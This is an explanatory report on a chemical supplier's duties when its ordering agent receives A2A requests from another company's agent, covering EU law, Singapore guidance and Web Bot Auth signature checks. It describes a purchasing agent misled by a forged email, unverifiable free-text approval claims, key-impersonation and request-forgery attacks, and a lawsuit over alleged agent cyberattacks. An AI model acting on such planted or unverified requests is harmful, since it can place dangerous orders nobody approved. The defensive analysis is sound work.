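# What a company must do when another company's AI agent sends its agent a request

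## How one company's agent comes to act on another's request

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. The paper distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from conventional programs, which need exact instructions. An agent acts directly on the outside world and can work from loose instructions. For example, "keep the hotels stocked with cleaning supplies" may be enough to start it ordering.

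Agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note, so a company or a person has to answer for what they do. The company that deploys and controls an agent is its operator. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of how organisations govern their agents, regulators argue that responsibility should lie with the operator and not with the vendor of the underlying model. But practitioners in the study struggle to keep human oversight of every agent, and they fear agents that keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to switch them off. Such an owner is the agent's overseer, the person at the operator who is able and authorised to supervise, correct or stop it. A company can easily operate an agent without anyone actually doing the overseer's job.

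Trust is fairly simple while an agent works inside one company's software, because the company chose the model, the tools and the permissions. The components that the application trusts are already known (Xu, 2026, *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*). That is no longer true once the agent takes requests from other companies' agents.

### The hotel group and the chemical supplier

In an invented example, a hotel group runs a purchasing agent, and a chemical supplier runs an ordering agent that accepts orders from customers' agents. The purchasing agent sends the ordering agent a request for twenty drums of a restricted product, which the supplier may sell only to some buyers. The supplier has served the hotel group before, but has never delivered to the address in the request.

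The hotel group's agent sends the request, so it is the calling agent, and the hotel group is the calling operator. The supplier's agent receives the request and may carry it out, so it is the called agent, and the supplier is the called operator.

The two agents communicate over Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets one agent find another and give it tasks. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open technology projects. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list a connector released on 2 November that still targets that version. A2A is easily confused with the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), MCP connects AI applications to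 tools and data, while A2A handles communication between independent agents.

It is harder to establish how common such exchanges are. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations supporting the protocol and reports production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones. But the foundation is describing a project it hosts, and its figure measures support rather than the number of requests. In its most detailed example, Huawei's phone assistant hands work to apps on Huawei's own platform, so the parties already have a relationship. The shopping and merchant agents that Google Cloud and PayPal are connecting over A2A are closer to the hotel case.

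### One exchange, step by step

The exchange starts with the agent card, a file that the called agent publishes, normally at a fixed address on its operator's website. The card lists the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it takes requests and the credentials a caller needs. The hotel group's agent reads in the supplier's card that the ordering agent sells chemicals, and finds out how to log in. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, notes that the supplier writes its own card and does not have to sign it.

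The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an agent to make a card available if it receives tasks, but not if it only sends them. The hotel group's agent can therefore look up the supplier's agent before contacting it, while the supplier may have nothing comparable to look up about the hotel group's agent.

Next the calling agent sends a message. The called agent can answer a trivial query with a message of its own, but for anything longer it opens a task, a unit of work with an identification number that the called agent assigns. The task then moves through a set of states:

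| State | Meaning | In the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The called agent has acknowledged the task | The order has arrived |
| Working | The called agent is processing it | The supplier's agent checks stock and books a lorry |
| Input required | The task pauses for more information | The supplier's agent asks what the product is for |
| Authorisation required | The task pauses for an approval or a credential | The supplier's agent asks for the hotel group's approval of the new address |
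| Completed | The task has finished successfully | The supplier's agent confirms the shipment |
| Failed | The task has ended in an error | The stock system crashed |
| Cancelled | The task stopped before it was complete | The hotel group's agent withdrew the order in time |
| Rejected | The called agent has declined the task | The supplier's agent will not ship to that address |

(A ninth state, "unspecified", covers tasks whose condition is unknown.)

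The last four rows are final, and the differences between them matter to a company that may later have to explain its actions. "Failed" means there was an error, while "rejected" means the called agent decided, at the outset or partway through, that it couldn't or wouldn't go on. "Completed" means only that the called agent finished the work, and isn't evidence that anyone at the hotel group wanted twenty drums. The hotel group's agent can request cancellation, but success isn't guaranteed, and it may be too late if the lorry has left.

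A finished task accepts no further messages, but a calling agent can open a new task. The supplier's agent could reject the order and receive it again a minute later, slightly reworded. A2A's task states don't prevent this, so a supplier that wants to enforce its refusals must keep its own record of them.

### What reaches the supplier

The order arrives with three kinds of information. Its headers, the technical lines at the top of any web request, give the destination, the format and the version of A2A. There is usually a credential, often a "bearer token", which is a string of characters that anyone holding it can use. The content may include files or structured data but is often plain text, such as "Please send twenty drums to the address below. Our facilities manager has approved this."

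That last sentence gives the supplier very weak evidence of a real approval, because the calling agent could also have written it after misreading its instructions or relying on a forged email. The message also labels the sender's role, but the label is "user" for everything that comes from the calling side, whether a person or software wrote it.

The supplier does not receive the agent's approval limits, the name of a responsible person at the hotel group, or the instructions that the hotel group gave its agent. Without the instructions, it can't tell whether the agent was told to "restock the pools" or "buy whatever this email asks for". The message format in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has no dedicated field for any of this information, or for the name of the calling company. It does have an open-ended field for extra data, and two companies can agree on an extension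 that gives such data a fixed meaning. Even then, the supplier would be relying on what the calling agent reports about itself, unless something independent confirmed it.

This is partly by design, because the protocol lets agents work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. According to Ghumare, one side sees only the other's card, a task number and the states the task passes through. This makes commercial sense, since a hotel group does not want to show its budget and internal rules to everyone who sells it chemicals. But it means the called operator has to decide with less information than the calling operator has.

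### Why neither company supervises the exchange

In an ordinary sale, a purchasing clerk would have phoned the supplier, and a sales clerk who found the address odd would have said so. The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A agents as delegating tasks "without a human brokering the handoff". The savings come from leaving out that human, who is also the person most likely to have questioned the address.

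Each company can supervise its own agent carefully and still miss the problem. Suppose the hotel group's agent took the new address from a forged email. The hotel group's overseer checks its log and sees an order for a product the group often buys, while the supplier's overseer sees, in a separate log, an order from an existing customer with a valid credential. The hotel group could have found that it has no hotel at that address, and the supplier could have noticed that twenty drums were going somewhere unusual. But no one has both facts or is responsible for putting them together.

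Speed makes this worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work between organisations, warns that a failure can spread through a system faster than a person can step in, and that escalation procedures designed for a human pace become overloaded. It adds that many copies of one agent share the same flaw. If the hotel group runs a copy for each of forty hotels, one forged email template could produce forty bad orders before anyone reads the first.

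According to the same framework, human organisations have long dealt with unreliable actors by separating duties, so that nobody can both initiate and approve an action with serious consequences. Between two companies, the supplier is naturally placed to provide the second check. But it can do so only if its agent checks incoming requests rather than simply following them as instructions.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that records cannot support oversight or a judgment about liability unless they show who controlled each part of a workflow, what evidence was available and when somebody could have intervened. A2A does not guarantee such a record. The called agent determines which messages stay in a task's history, and messages from before the task opened may be missing, so a supplier that wants a full record has to keep one deliberately.

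### What a signature proves

Most proposals for telling callers apart use public-key signatures. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. To sign a message, the signer's software combines the message with the private key to produce a string of characters, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made from this exact message with the matching private key. If someone changes "two drums" to "twenty drums" after signing, the check fails. Publishing the public key is safe because deriving the private key from it is infeasible in practice. The check proves that whoever controlled the private key signed the message, but it does not prove who that was, and a thief who steals the key can produce valid signatures.

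A2A already provides for signatures on agent cards, but these protect the caller, by showing that nobody has altered the card. The Agentic AI Foundation presents them as a form of "cryptographic identity verification", which seems to overstate what they do. In the second part of his guide, on the foundation's own website, Ghumare writes that signing secures the card's integrity but does not settle identity, so the reader still has to decide separately whether to deal with the organisation behind the key. A supplier that receives a signed order has to make the same decision about the organisation that signed it.

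### Four separate questions

For the supplier, "can we trust this request?" breaks down into four questions:

1. Who signed it?
2. Which company is that?
3. Did the calling agent have authority, that is, its own operator's permission to ask for this particular thing?
4. Is the task acceptable, whoever is asking?

A request can pass one check and fail the next. Suppose a supplier receives an order for twenty drums of a restricted product, apparently from a hotel group's agent, for delivery to a private flat. The signature may be valid, but the key may belong to a firm registered last week under a name very like the hotel group's. If the key does belong to the hotel group, the agent may have permission to order only five drums. Even if the facilities manager approved all twenty, the supplier may be barred from sending the product to a private flat.

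Researchers draw similar distinctions. Chan and colleagues treat linking an agent to a legal person as a separate task, and compare it to the number plate and registry that connect a car to its driver. In 2025, they found no authentication system for dealings between agents comparable to the ones people use to log in to a bank. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), an experimental study of requests that pass through several agents, distinguishes authenticating the current request from checking the authority it inherits along the chain. If the hotel group's agent were forwarding an order from an events company's agent, the supplier could confirm who sent the last message and still not know whether the person at the start of the chain had any right to place the order. Xu writes that an agent that receives requests should not accept every one that names a known agent.

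### Three senses of "must"

"The supplier must check who is asking" can mean three things. It can mean that the supplier has a legal duty, imposed by a statute, a regulation or a court, and can face a penalty or a claim for damages if it doesn't check.

A "must" can also come from a protocol or a contract. A2A's specification marks many requirements with "MUST" in capitals, including the requirement that called agents authenticate every incoming request. The capitals follow RFC 2119, a convention for internet standards in which "MUST" marks an absolute requirement and "SHOULD" a strong recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. If a supplier ignores a "MUST", its software does not conform to A2A, but the supplier has not broken any law for that reason alone. If its contract with the hotel group promises conformity with A2A, however, the hotel group can pursue the lapse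 as a breach of contract.

Some rules are only recommendations, made in a regulator's non-binding guidance, a "SHOULD" in a specification or a research paper. For example, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that each agent should have an identifiable and answerable party behind it. This is sensible advice, and a court might one day consider such advice when deciding what a careful company would have done. But the supplier can disregard it today without breaching a statute or a contract, unless one of them already requires the same thing.

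## Which laws and official guidance bind the receiving company

A chemical supplier that takes orders through an AI agent both sells goods and uses an AI system, and it has legal duties in both roles. The two EU laws that matter most to the hotel case have no separate category for a company that receives requests from another company's agent. The EU AI Act divides companies into providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others. The EU's law on chemicals that people can turn into explosives distinguishes sellers, professional users, online marketplaces and members of the public.

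So the supplier has to work out its duties indirectly. The AI Act covers it as the user of its own agent. The chemicals law covers it as the seller of the drums and demands far more of it.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that existing law cannot cope with agents that deal with other companies. They accept that protocols such as A2A can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it its authority. They propose a register that ties each agent to an identified person or company, and are promoting their own architecture for it, which gives them a reason to describe the gap in the law as wide. The gap looks narrower for some requests, because a seller can have a duty to check the buyer even when an agent's legal status is unsettled.

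### The EU AI Act and the supplier's own agent

Under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a "deployer" is a company that uses an AI system under its own authority. The "provider" is the company that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The supplier is the deployer of its ordering agent, and is probably also the provider if it built the agent itself.

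Most of the act's duties for deployers are in Article 26, which applies only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring of individuals or the safe operation of water and electricity supplies. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. An agent that sells cleaning chemicals to businesses doesn't obviously belong to either group. The act classifies a system by its purpose, even if the goods it sells are dangerous, so Article 26 probably doesn't apply to the supplier.

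The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would apply to an employer whose agent ranks job applicants, including applicants whose details come from a recruitment agency's agent. Article 14 requires the provider of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding its output and stopping it. Article 26 requires the employer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

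The employer must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow its instructions for use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices such products. After a serious incident, which can include a breach of anti-discrimination law, the employer must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

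All of this concerns the employer's own system. Suppose somebody has hijacked the recruitment agency's agent and is using it to send invented applicants. The employer's staff may notice, but Article 26 doesn't require them to find out who operates the agency's agent or to warn the agency. The closest provision requires the deployer to keep input data relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but only to the extent that the deployer controls the data. An invented applicant with a realistic CV might still meet that standard.

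The agency has Article 26 duties only if its agent is high-risk, and an agent that just forwards application forms may not be. So one company in an exchange can have these duties when the other has none.

Neither company has high-risk duties under the AI Act yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

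Article 50, which deals with disclosure, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. When the hotel group's agent writes to the supplier's agent, there is no person to inform. The duty may arise if a sales clerk at the supplier joins the conversation, but the clerk would learn only that the buyer is software, not which company runs it or whether anyone there wanted twenty drums.

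### A duty that comes with the product

Suppose the drums contain an explosives precursor, an industrial chemical that someone could also turn into a home-made explosive. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) then governs the sale. Its strictest rules cover "restricted" precursors, which are certain listed chemicals above a set concentration. Article 5 bars sellers from supplying these to members of the public, except under licence in countries that have chosen to issue licences. A business can buy them if it sells precursors itself or is a "professional user", meaning it has a demonstrable need connected with its trade.

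A company counts as a member of the public if it is buying for a purpose unconnected with its trade. The supplier must therefore check the purpose of the purchase, as well as confirming that the hotel group exists and is a business.

The duty doesn't depend on how the order arrives. Article 2 exempts some goods, such as pyrotechnic articles and prescribed medicines, but it has no exemption for orders that software places or accepts. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) apply the checks to every sale, whether or not the seller and the customer are physically present, and to sellers outside the EU who supply customers inside it. Both texts predate A2A by several years, but the supplier would still struggle to argue that automating its order desk removed the duty.

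### Who is buying, and what for

Article 8 requires the supplier to ask a business customer for:

- proof of identity of the individual entitled to represent the customer
- the customer's trade, name, address and VAT or other registration number
- the intended use of the chemical

The supplier must then assess whether the intended use fits the buyer's trade. Pool maintenance is a plausible reason for a hotel group to buy chemicals, but less plausible if none of its hotels has a pool.

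The Standing Committee on Precursors' *Additional guidance on ‘Verification upon sale’* (2024) says a seller must do more than ask, even though Article 8 uses the word "request". The committee, which brings together national authorities, industry and the Commission, cites the article's title, "Verification upon sale", and its purpose of keeping these chemicals out of the wrong hands. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. But the argument is convincing, because collecting identity papers without examining them would not keep a chemical from anyone.

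Article 8 requires the supplier to verify the identity of a human being who is entitled to represent the customer. The hotel group's agent can send a company name, a VAT number and a sentence about pools, but it can't be that person, and a valid signature on the order doesn't meet the requirement either. National authorities decide what proof they accept. According to the Standing Committee on Precursors, this can be a passport, an identity card, a driving licence or an official electronic identification. Some countries may also accept a video call if the picture and sound are good enough.

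The person also needs permission from the company. The European Commission advises sellers to check that the customer's representative can show confirmation from their employer that they may buy or receive restricted precursors. Its example is a university student who knows the university's address, its VAT number and the common uses of the chemical. The student sounds like a professional user but is unlikely to have permission to buy for the university. A calling agent can likewise have every detail about its company but no permission to make the purchase.

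The Commission explains that in its guidelines "should" generally marks an obligation under the regulation, while "could" and "are recommended to" mark good practice. "SHOULD" is weaker in A2A's specification, so a developer who builds the supplier's agent from both documents could easily treat a legal duty as optional.

### Why the new address matters

The supplier doesn't have to repeat these checks if it has verified the customer within the past year and the new transaction does not "significantly deviate" from earlier ones. Without this exception, automated ordering would hardly be practical, because someone would have to produce identity papers for each routine delivery.

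But the European Commission gives a changed delivery address as an example of a significant deviation. Its other examples are a much larger quantity without a logical explanation and a change in the customer's address, contact details, payment method or delivery method. In the hotel case the supplier therefore has to verify the customer again, even if it did so last month and the agent's credential is valid. The Commission calls these examples only "indications", so the supplier might argue that a delivery to a newly opened hotel is routine. But it would need to know that the hotel exists, which it can't learn from the order alone.

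The Standing Committee on Precursors interprets "sale" to include the handover, so the supplier must finish verifying identity before the driver unloads the drums. The supplier, or the transport company on its behalf, should also check that the person who receives them is authorised to do so. The supplier remains responsible even if it tells the transport company to inspect the documents. The committee gives a closed warehouse where badges control entry and exit as an example of a suitable arrangement. It warns sellers never to deliver to a place without appropriate supervision, which would rule out leaving the drums behind a locked building.

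The supplier must keep the verification details for 18 months and produce them when inspectors or the police ask. The Commission's minimum record of the identity check is the name and number on the document. Data protection law applies to whatever the supplier keeps. An ordinary A2A task history is unlikely to be enough, because the person may have shown the document on a video call outside the protocol.

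Article 7 of the regulation requires the seller to ensure that its sales personnel know which products contain precursors and what the rules are, and to be able to demonstrate this to inspectors. An agent isn't personnel, and the regulation doesn't specify what a seller should do when no salesperson takes part. One recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) suggests including information about precursors in a product's barcode. For an ordering agent, the natural equivalent is a marker in the product data that triggers the checks automatically. The people who configure the agent would still need training on the products and rules.

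### Refusing and reporting a suspicious order

The supplier may refuse an order if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the intended use is legitimate. Under Article 9, it must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of considering it suspicious. The report goes to the national contact point, which each EU member state must keep available day and night. Attempted transactions count too, so a supplier that rejects the task must still report it. The report must include everything that aroused suspicion, but it needs to identify the customer only "if possible". A supplier must therefore report even if it never found out who was behind the calling agent.

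The threshold for reporting is slightly unclear. The regulation defines a suspicious transaction as one where there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the chemical is meant for illegal explosives, and the Commission's guidelines link reporting to that suspicion. But Article 8 describes orders where the seller merely doubts that the use is legitimate, and then requires the seller to report "such transactions". A changed address is not enough under either reading. If the supplier calls the hotel group and learns that it has no hotel there and never approved the order, the case for reporting becomes much stronger.

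Article 9 also lists behaviour that a seller must take into account. A customer may be unclear about the intended use, or unable to explain it plausibly. A customer may want unusual quantities, combinations or concentrations, refuse to prove their identity, or insist on an unusual method of payment. Vague or implausible explanations are a less useful sign when the buyer is an AI agent than when it is a person. An agent can describe a plausible use, such as pool maintenance, even if it is false, and may fail to explain a genuine order because nobody told it what the order was for. Identity documents and order quantities give the supplier more reliable evidence to check.

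The regulation accommodates new ways of ordering because it requires sellers to have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, adapted to the environment in which they sell. A supplier that accepts orders from agents would have difficulty defending procedures designed only for telephone and in-store orders.

If the supplier's agent flags an order early on Saturday and nobody reads the flag until Monday, it is unclear from the text when the 24-hour limit starts. The supplier could argue that it starts on Monday, because only a person can consider something suspicious, but relying on that argument would be risky when the contact point was open all weekend. It is safer to send such flags to someone on duty.

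Article 9 doesn't require the supplier to tell the hotel group. So the authorities may learn of the order within a day while the hotel group's agent, still acting on the forged email, tries another supplier. If the agents meet on an online marketplace, the marketplace must also report suspicious transactions. It must take measures to help its sellers meet their own duties, but it doesn't have to verify the buyer itself.

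Each member state sets its own penalties for breaches. The EU adopted the duties described here in 2019, and a revision may change them. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, an entry in a Norwegian register of EU legislation, records a Commission initiative from July 2024 and a consultation that ran from March to June 2025.

The regulation shows that lawmakers can require a thorough check on a buyer without a theory of what an AI agent is. But the regulation is narrow. If the hotel group's agent had ordered ordinary detergent, none of these duties would apply. The checks also need a person with a document, which may take hours when the agents could finish the sale in seconds. Blycha and colleagues complain that legal processes don't work at the speed of agents, and that is true here. Still, a few hours' delay seems reasonable for twenty drums of an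 explosives precursor.

### Singapore's guidance for companies that use agents

Singapore has official guidance written specifically for AI agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends good practice to organisations that deploy agents, but creates no legal duties. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body, launched it in January 2026 and published version 1.5 on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies.

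IMDA recommends that every agent have its own identity, which others can verify cryptographically. The organisation running the agent should tie that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. If the hotel group did all this, the supplier would have a much better chance of finding someone responsible, but the supplier can't make the hotel group follow the advice. Tying an agent to a supervising agent also seems a weak form of accountability, because the supplier could trace the order back and find only another agent. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when agents create other agents.

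Under the framework, the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, are accountable for what the agents do. The supplier would therefore have to answer for its own agent's decision to ship, whatever the hotel group's agent told it. For dealings with outside parties, IMDA recommends clear obligations in contracts, disclosure of what an agent can do and access to logs. If the other party can't offer these, IMDA advises the organisation to consider another product or a more limited use.

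This is sound advice for choosing a vendor, and most of the outside parties IMDA names are vendors, such as model developers and tool hosts. It helps less when an unfamiliar agent places an order, because the supplier may have no contract with the agent's operator and no right to see its logs. IMDA does warn that outcomes are harder to test and anticipate when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if a company can't see inside the other organisation's system.

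IMDA's advice on human approval is more useful to the supplier. IMDA recommends that a person approve actions that are high-stakes, hard to reverse or unusual. One of its examples is a delivery route twice as long as the median, and an order to an unknown address is a similar anomaly. If no approver can be reached, the agent should deny the action by default. IMDA also suggests measuring how often approvers overrule the agent and how long they take. The supplier could use these figures to spot a clerk who approves every order within two seconds and is probably not checking them.

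IMDA prefers structured formats to free text for messages between agents, because free text can carry instructions that nobody intended to pass on. The supplier could accept the product code, quantity and address in fixed fields, and ignore any free-text claim that the facilities manager has approved the order.

One case study in the framework is close to the supplier's position. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal AI agents and built a separate one, Howard, to answer questions from outsiders. It judged Howard riskier than the internal agents because outsiders can message it, so employees vet what they send before Howard receives it. Vetting would probably stop the hotel order, but it also brings back the human that agent-to-agent ordering was meant to remove. Stability expects to drop the vetting as Howard becomes more reliable. The pharmaceutical company MSD takes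 a blunter approach to agents that come with other companies' software. By default, it confines them to the vendor's own ecosystem and doesn't let them act freely across MSD's data and systems.

### The United States and other countries

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST develops technical standards and guidance but generally does not regulate private companies. Whatever the initiative produces will bind a supplier only if a law or contract adopts it.

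Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract without anyone reviewing what they did. The rule doesn't require a seller to find out who is behind the buyer's program.

According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, including the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. Because the defendant is on the sending side, even a ruling for California might not establish what a receiving company must do.

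A supplier that sells in China or a US state has to check the law there separately, because complying with the EU's rules or following Singapore's guidance may not be enough.

| Source | Does it bind the called operator? | Checking | Refusing | Notifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, if its own system is high-risk, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Oversee and monitor its own system; no duty to identify the caller | Suspend its own system if it presents a risk | Provider or distributor, and the authority; after a serious incident, the provider first |
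| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, if it provides a system that deals directly with people | No duty to identify the caller | No duty to refuse | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| European Parliament and Council, Regulation 2019/1148 | Yes, if it sells the listed chemicals | Identity of the customer's representative, business details and intended use | No supply to the public without a licence; may refuse doubtful orders | National contact point, within 24 hours |
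| European Commission, guidelines on that regulation | No, but they explain binding duties | Representative's permission to buy; fresh checks after a change of address | May refuse if the intended use is doubtful | National contact point, on suspicion of illegal explosives |
| Standing Committee on Precursors, additional guidance | No | Verify identity as well as requesting it; check who receives the goods | No delivery to places without proper supervision | No separate advice |
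| IMDA, Singapore framework | No | Verifiable identities for a company's own agents; human approval of unusual actions | Deny by default if no approver is reachable | Alert the company's own staff to unusual behaviour |
| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | No, unless a law or contract adopts its results | No duty of its own | No duty of its own | No duty of its own |

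## How a signed agent request is checked

None of these laws and guidelines, including Singapore's advice on verifiable identities, specifies how the supplier's software should recognise the hotel group's agent. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing one method, called Web Bot Auth. It lets an automated client sign its web requests so that the receiver can check them against a published key. A2A messages travel as web requests, so the supplier could use this method to check orders.

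Web Bot Auth is based on the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures*, usually called RFC 9421. That standard covers signatures on web messages in general and leaves many choices open, such as which parts of a request to sign and where to find the key. Web Bot Auth is a profile of RFC 9421, which means it settles some of those choices in advance. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version, which the working group adopted as a draft on 1 September 2026. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which runs and protects web traffic for other companies, and Major works for Google. The draft is unfinished, so its details may change, and it expires on 5 March 2027.

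Websites have mostly recognised bots by their internet (IP) address or by the user-agent string, a line in which the client describes itself. Anyone can copy a user-agent string, and a cloud company's IP address reveals little about the customer renting it. Two companies can share a secret such as a bearer token, but an agent that deals with thousands of companies would have to manage a separate one for each.

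The hotel group and the supplier already know each other and could manage a shared secret, but the supplier could then, in principle, forge an order and blame the hotel group. Meunier and Major forbid signatures based on shared secrets, partly because such signatures can't show which party signed. A public-key signature avoids this problem, which would matter if the companies later disagreed about who sent the order.

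### A sample request

Suppose the hotel group's agent signs its order with the minimum that the draft requires. The request might look like this, with long values shortened and one header split over several lines:

```
POST /a2a HTTP/1.1
Host: orders.supplier.example
Content-Type: application/json
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.hotelgroup.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
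    created=1791363600;
    expires=1791367200;
    keyid="Hq7x...2Lw";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mT4c...9Q==:

{ ...the order for twenty drums... }
```

Three headers carry the signature, and the label "sig1" ties them together:

- Signature-Agent gives the address under which the hotel group publishes its public keys.
- Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers. It also gives the time of signing, the expiry time, an identifier for the key and a tag that marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature.
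- Signature contains the signature itself.

In this example the signature covers the host that should receive the request ("@authority") and the address in the Signature-Agent header. The two long numbers are times, 09:00 and 10:00 UTC on 7 October 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970. Every signature must have an expiry time, and Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.

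The hotel group publishes its public keys in its key directory, a file at a fixed path on its domain. Receivers can find the file from the address in the Signature-Agent header, so the two companies don't need to exchange keys beforehand.

### Six steps to verify it

The supplier's server follows a procedure that combines RFC 9421 with the draft's additions. In condensed form:

1. Parse the headers. The server reads the three headers and matches them by their label. It checks the tag, and checks that the signature covers every part of the request that the supplier requires.
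2. Resolve the Signature-Agent URL. The server fetches the key directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a fresh copy.
3. Find the key by its thumbprint. The "keyid" is a thumbprint, a short string calculated from the public key. The server looks in the directory for the key with that thumbprint.
4. Rebuild the signed components. The server takes the covered parts from the request it received and assembles them, in the listed order, into a text called the signature base.
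5. Check the signature and the time window. The server uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that text. It also checks that the signature hasn't expired and isn't older than the supplier allows.
6. Attribute the request to the URL. The server records that the request came from an agent that signs under this URL.

For the sample request, the server would rebuild this text in step 4:

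```
"@authority": orders.supplier.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agents.hotelgroup.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1791363600;expires=1791367200;
    keyid="Hq7x...2Lw";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

If somebody sent the same headers to a different supplier, the first line would be different and the check would fail.

In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison captured the headers that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent sent to a website. *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, a guide from the security company Castle, includes a sample of OpenAI's key directory, and the "keyid" in Willison's headers matches the identifier in that sample. A receiver could therefore have looked up the right key in the directory on OpenAI's website, without arranging anything with OpenAI beforehand. The key was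 due to expire on 8 August, four days after the agent signed the request.

Once the supplier has attributed a request to a URL, it can log, limit or block requests from that URL, much as it might with an IP address today. Because the URL, not the key, identifies the hotel group, the supplier will still recognise the group after it replaces its keys. To replace a key, the hotel group publishes the new one next to the old one, starts signing with the new one, and then removes the old one.

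### When a step fails

Meunier and Major advise receivers to distinguish three outcomes. A request is "verified" if it passes every check. It is "invalid" if it fails one, for example because the signature doesn't match or has expired. It is "unverified" if the server can't complete the checks, perhaps because the hotel group's directory is offline. If the server can't parse the headers, it may reply with error code 400, "Bad Request".

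Failure to load the hotel group's directory isn't evidence against the caller. If the supplier has no earlier copy of the directory, it must not attribute the request to the hotel group's URL. If it has a copy, it must not delete that copy because of the failure. Otherwise an outage at the hotel group would cancel its keys at every supplier.

If the directory loads but doesn't contain the key, the newly loaded directory replaces the supplier's older copy. The draft still classes the request as unverified, though a supplier could reasonably be more suspicious of it than of a request that arrives during an outage.

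Resolving the URL is itself risky, because an unknown caller chose the address that the supplier's server fetches. In an attack called server-side request forgery, the caller could give an address inside the supplier's own network. Meunier and Major recommend blocking internal addresses and limiting the size and duration of each fetch. They also forbid servers to follow redirects automatically, though elsewhere they only advise limiting the number of redirects, which looks like a leftover from an earlier version.

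A server can also check signatures but ignore the result, perhaps because a developer switched off enforcement while fixing something else. Genuine requests still go through, so ordinary testing won't reveal the problem. The IETF recommends also testing that the server rejects invalid signatures.

### Why the server needs the URL and the key together

Searching the supplier's store of keys by thumbprint alone would let an attacker impersonate the hotel group. A developer might build the store this way because a thumbprint already identifies a key.

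Suppose the attacker publishes a key at their own URL and sends the supplier a harmless signed request. The supplier's server fetches and stores the key. The attacker then signs an order for twenty drums with the same key, but puts the hotel group's URL in the Signature-Agent header. The server finds the key's thumbprint in its store and the signature matches, so the order appears to come from the hotel group.

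The server never fetches the hotel group's directory in this attack, so the hotel group can't detect the attack or stop it by changing its keys. The draft therefore requires servers to look up the key and the URL as a pair. The attacker's key isn't published in the hotel group's directory, so the lookup fails.

An attacker could also copy the hotel group's public key into their own directory. Jonathan Hoyland raised this risk at a working-group meeting in November 2025, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Under the current draft, the copy would be of little use. The attacker would still lack the private key, and they couldn't present the hotel group's requests as their own because the signatures cover the hotel group's URL. Meunier and Major recommend that a directory's server sign its response with the private key for each public key it lists, to show that the publisher holds those private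 keys. These signatures are optional, and the supplier can use a directory without them if it fetched the directory itself.

### What a valid signature proves

If all six steps succeed, the supplier knows that someone with a key published at that URL signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that this doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. They leave those judgments to the receiver.

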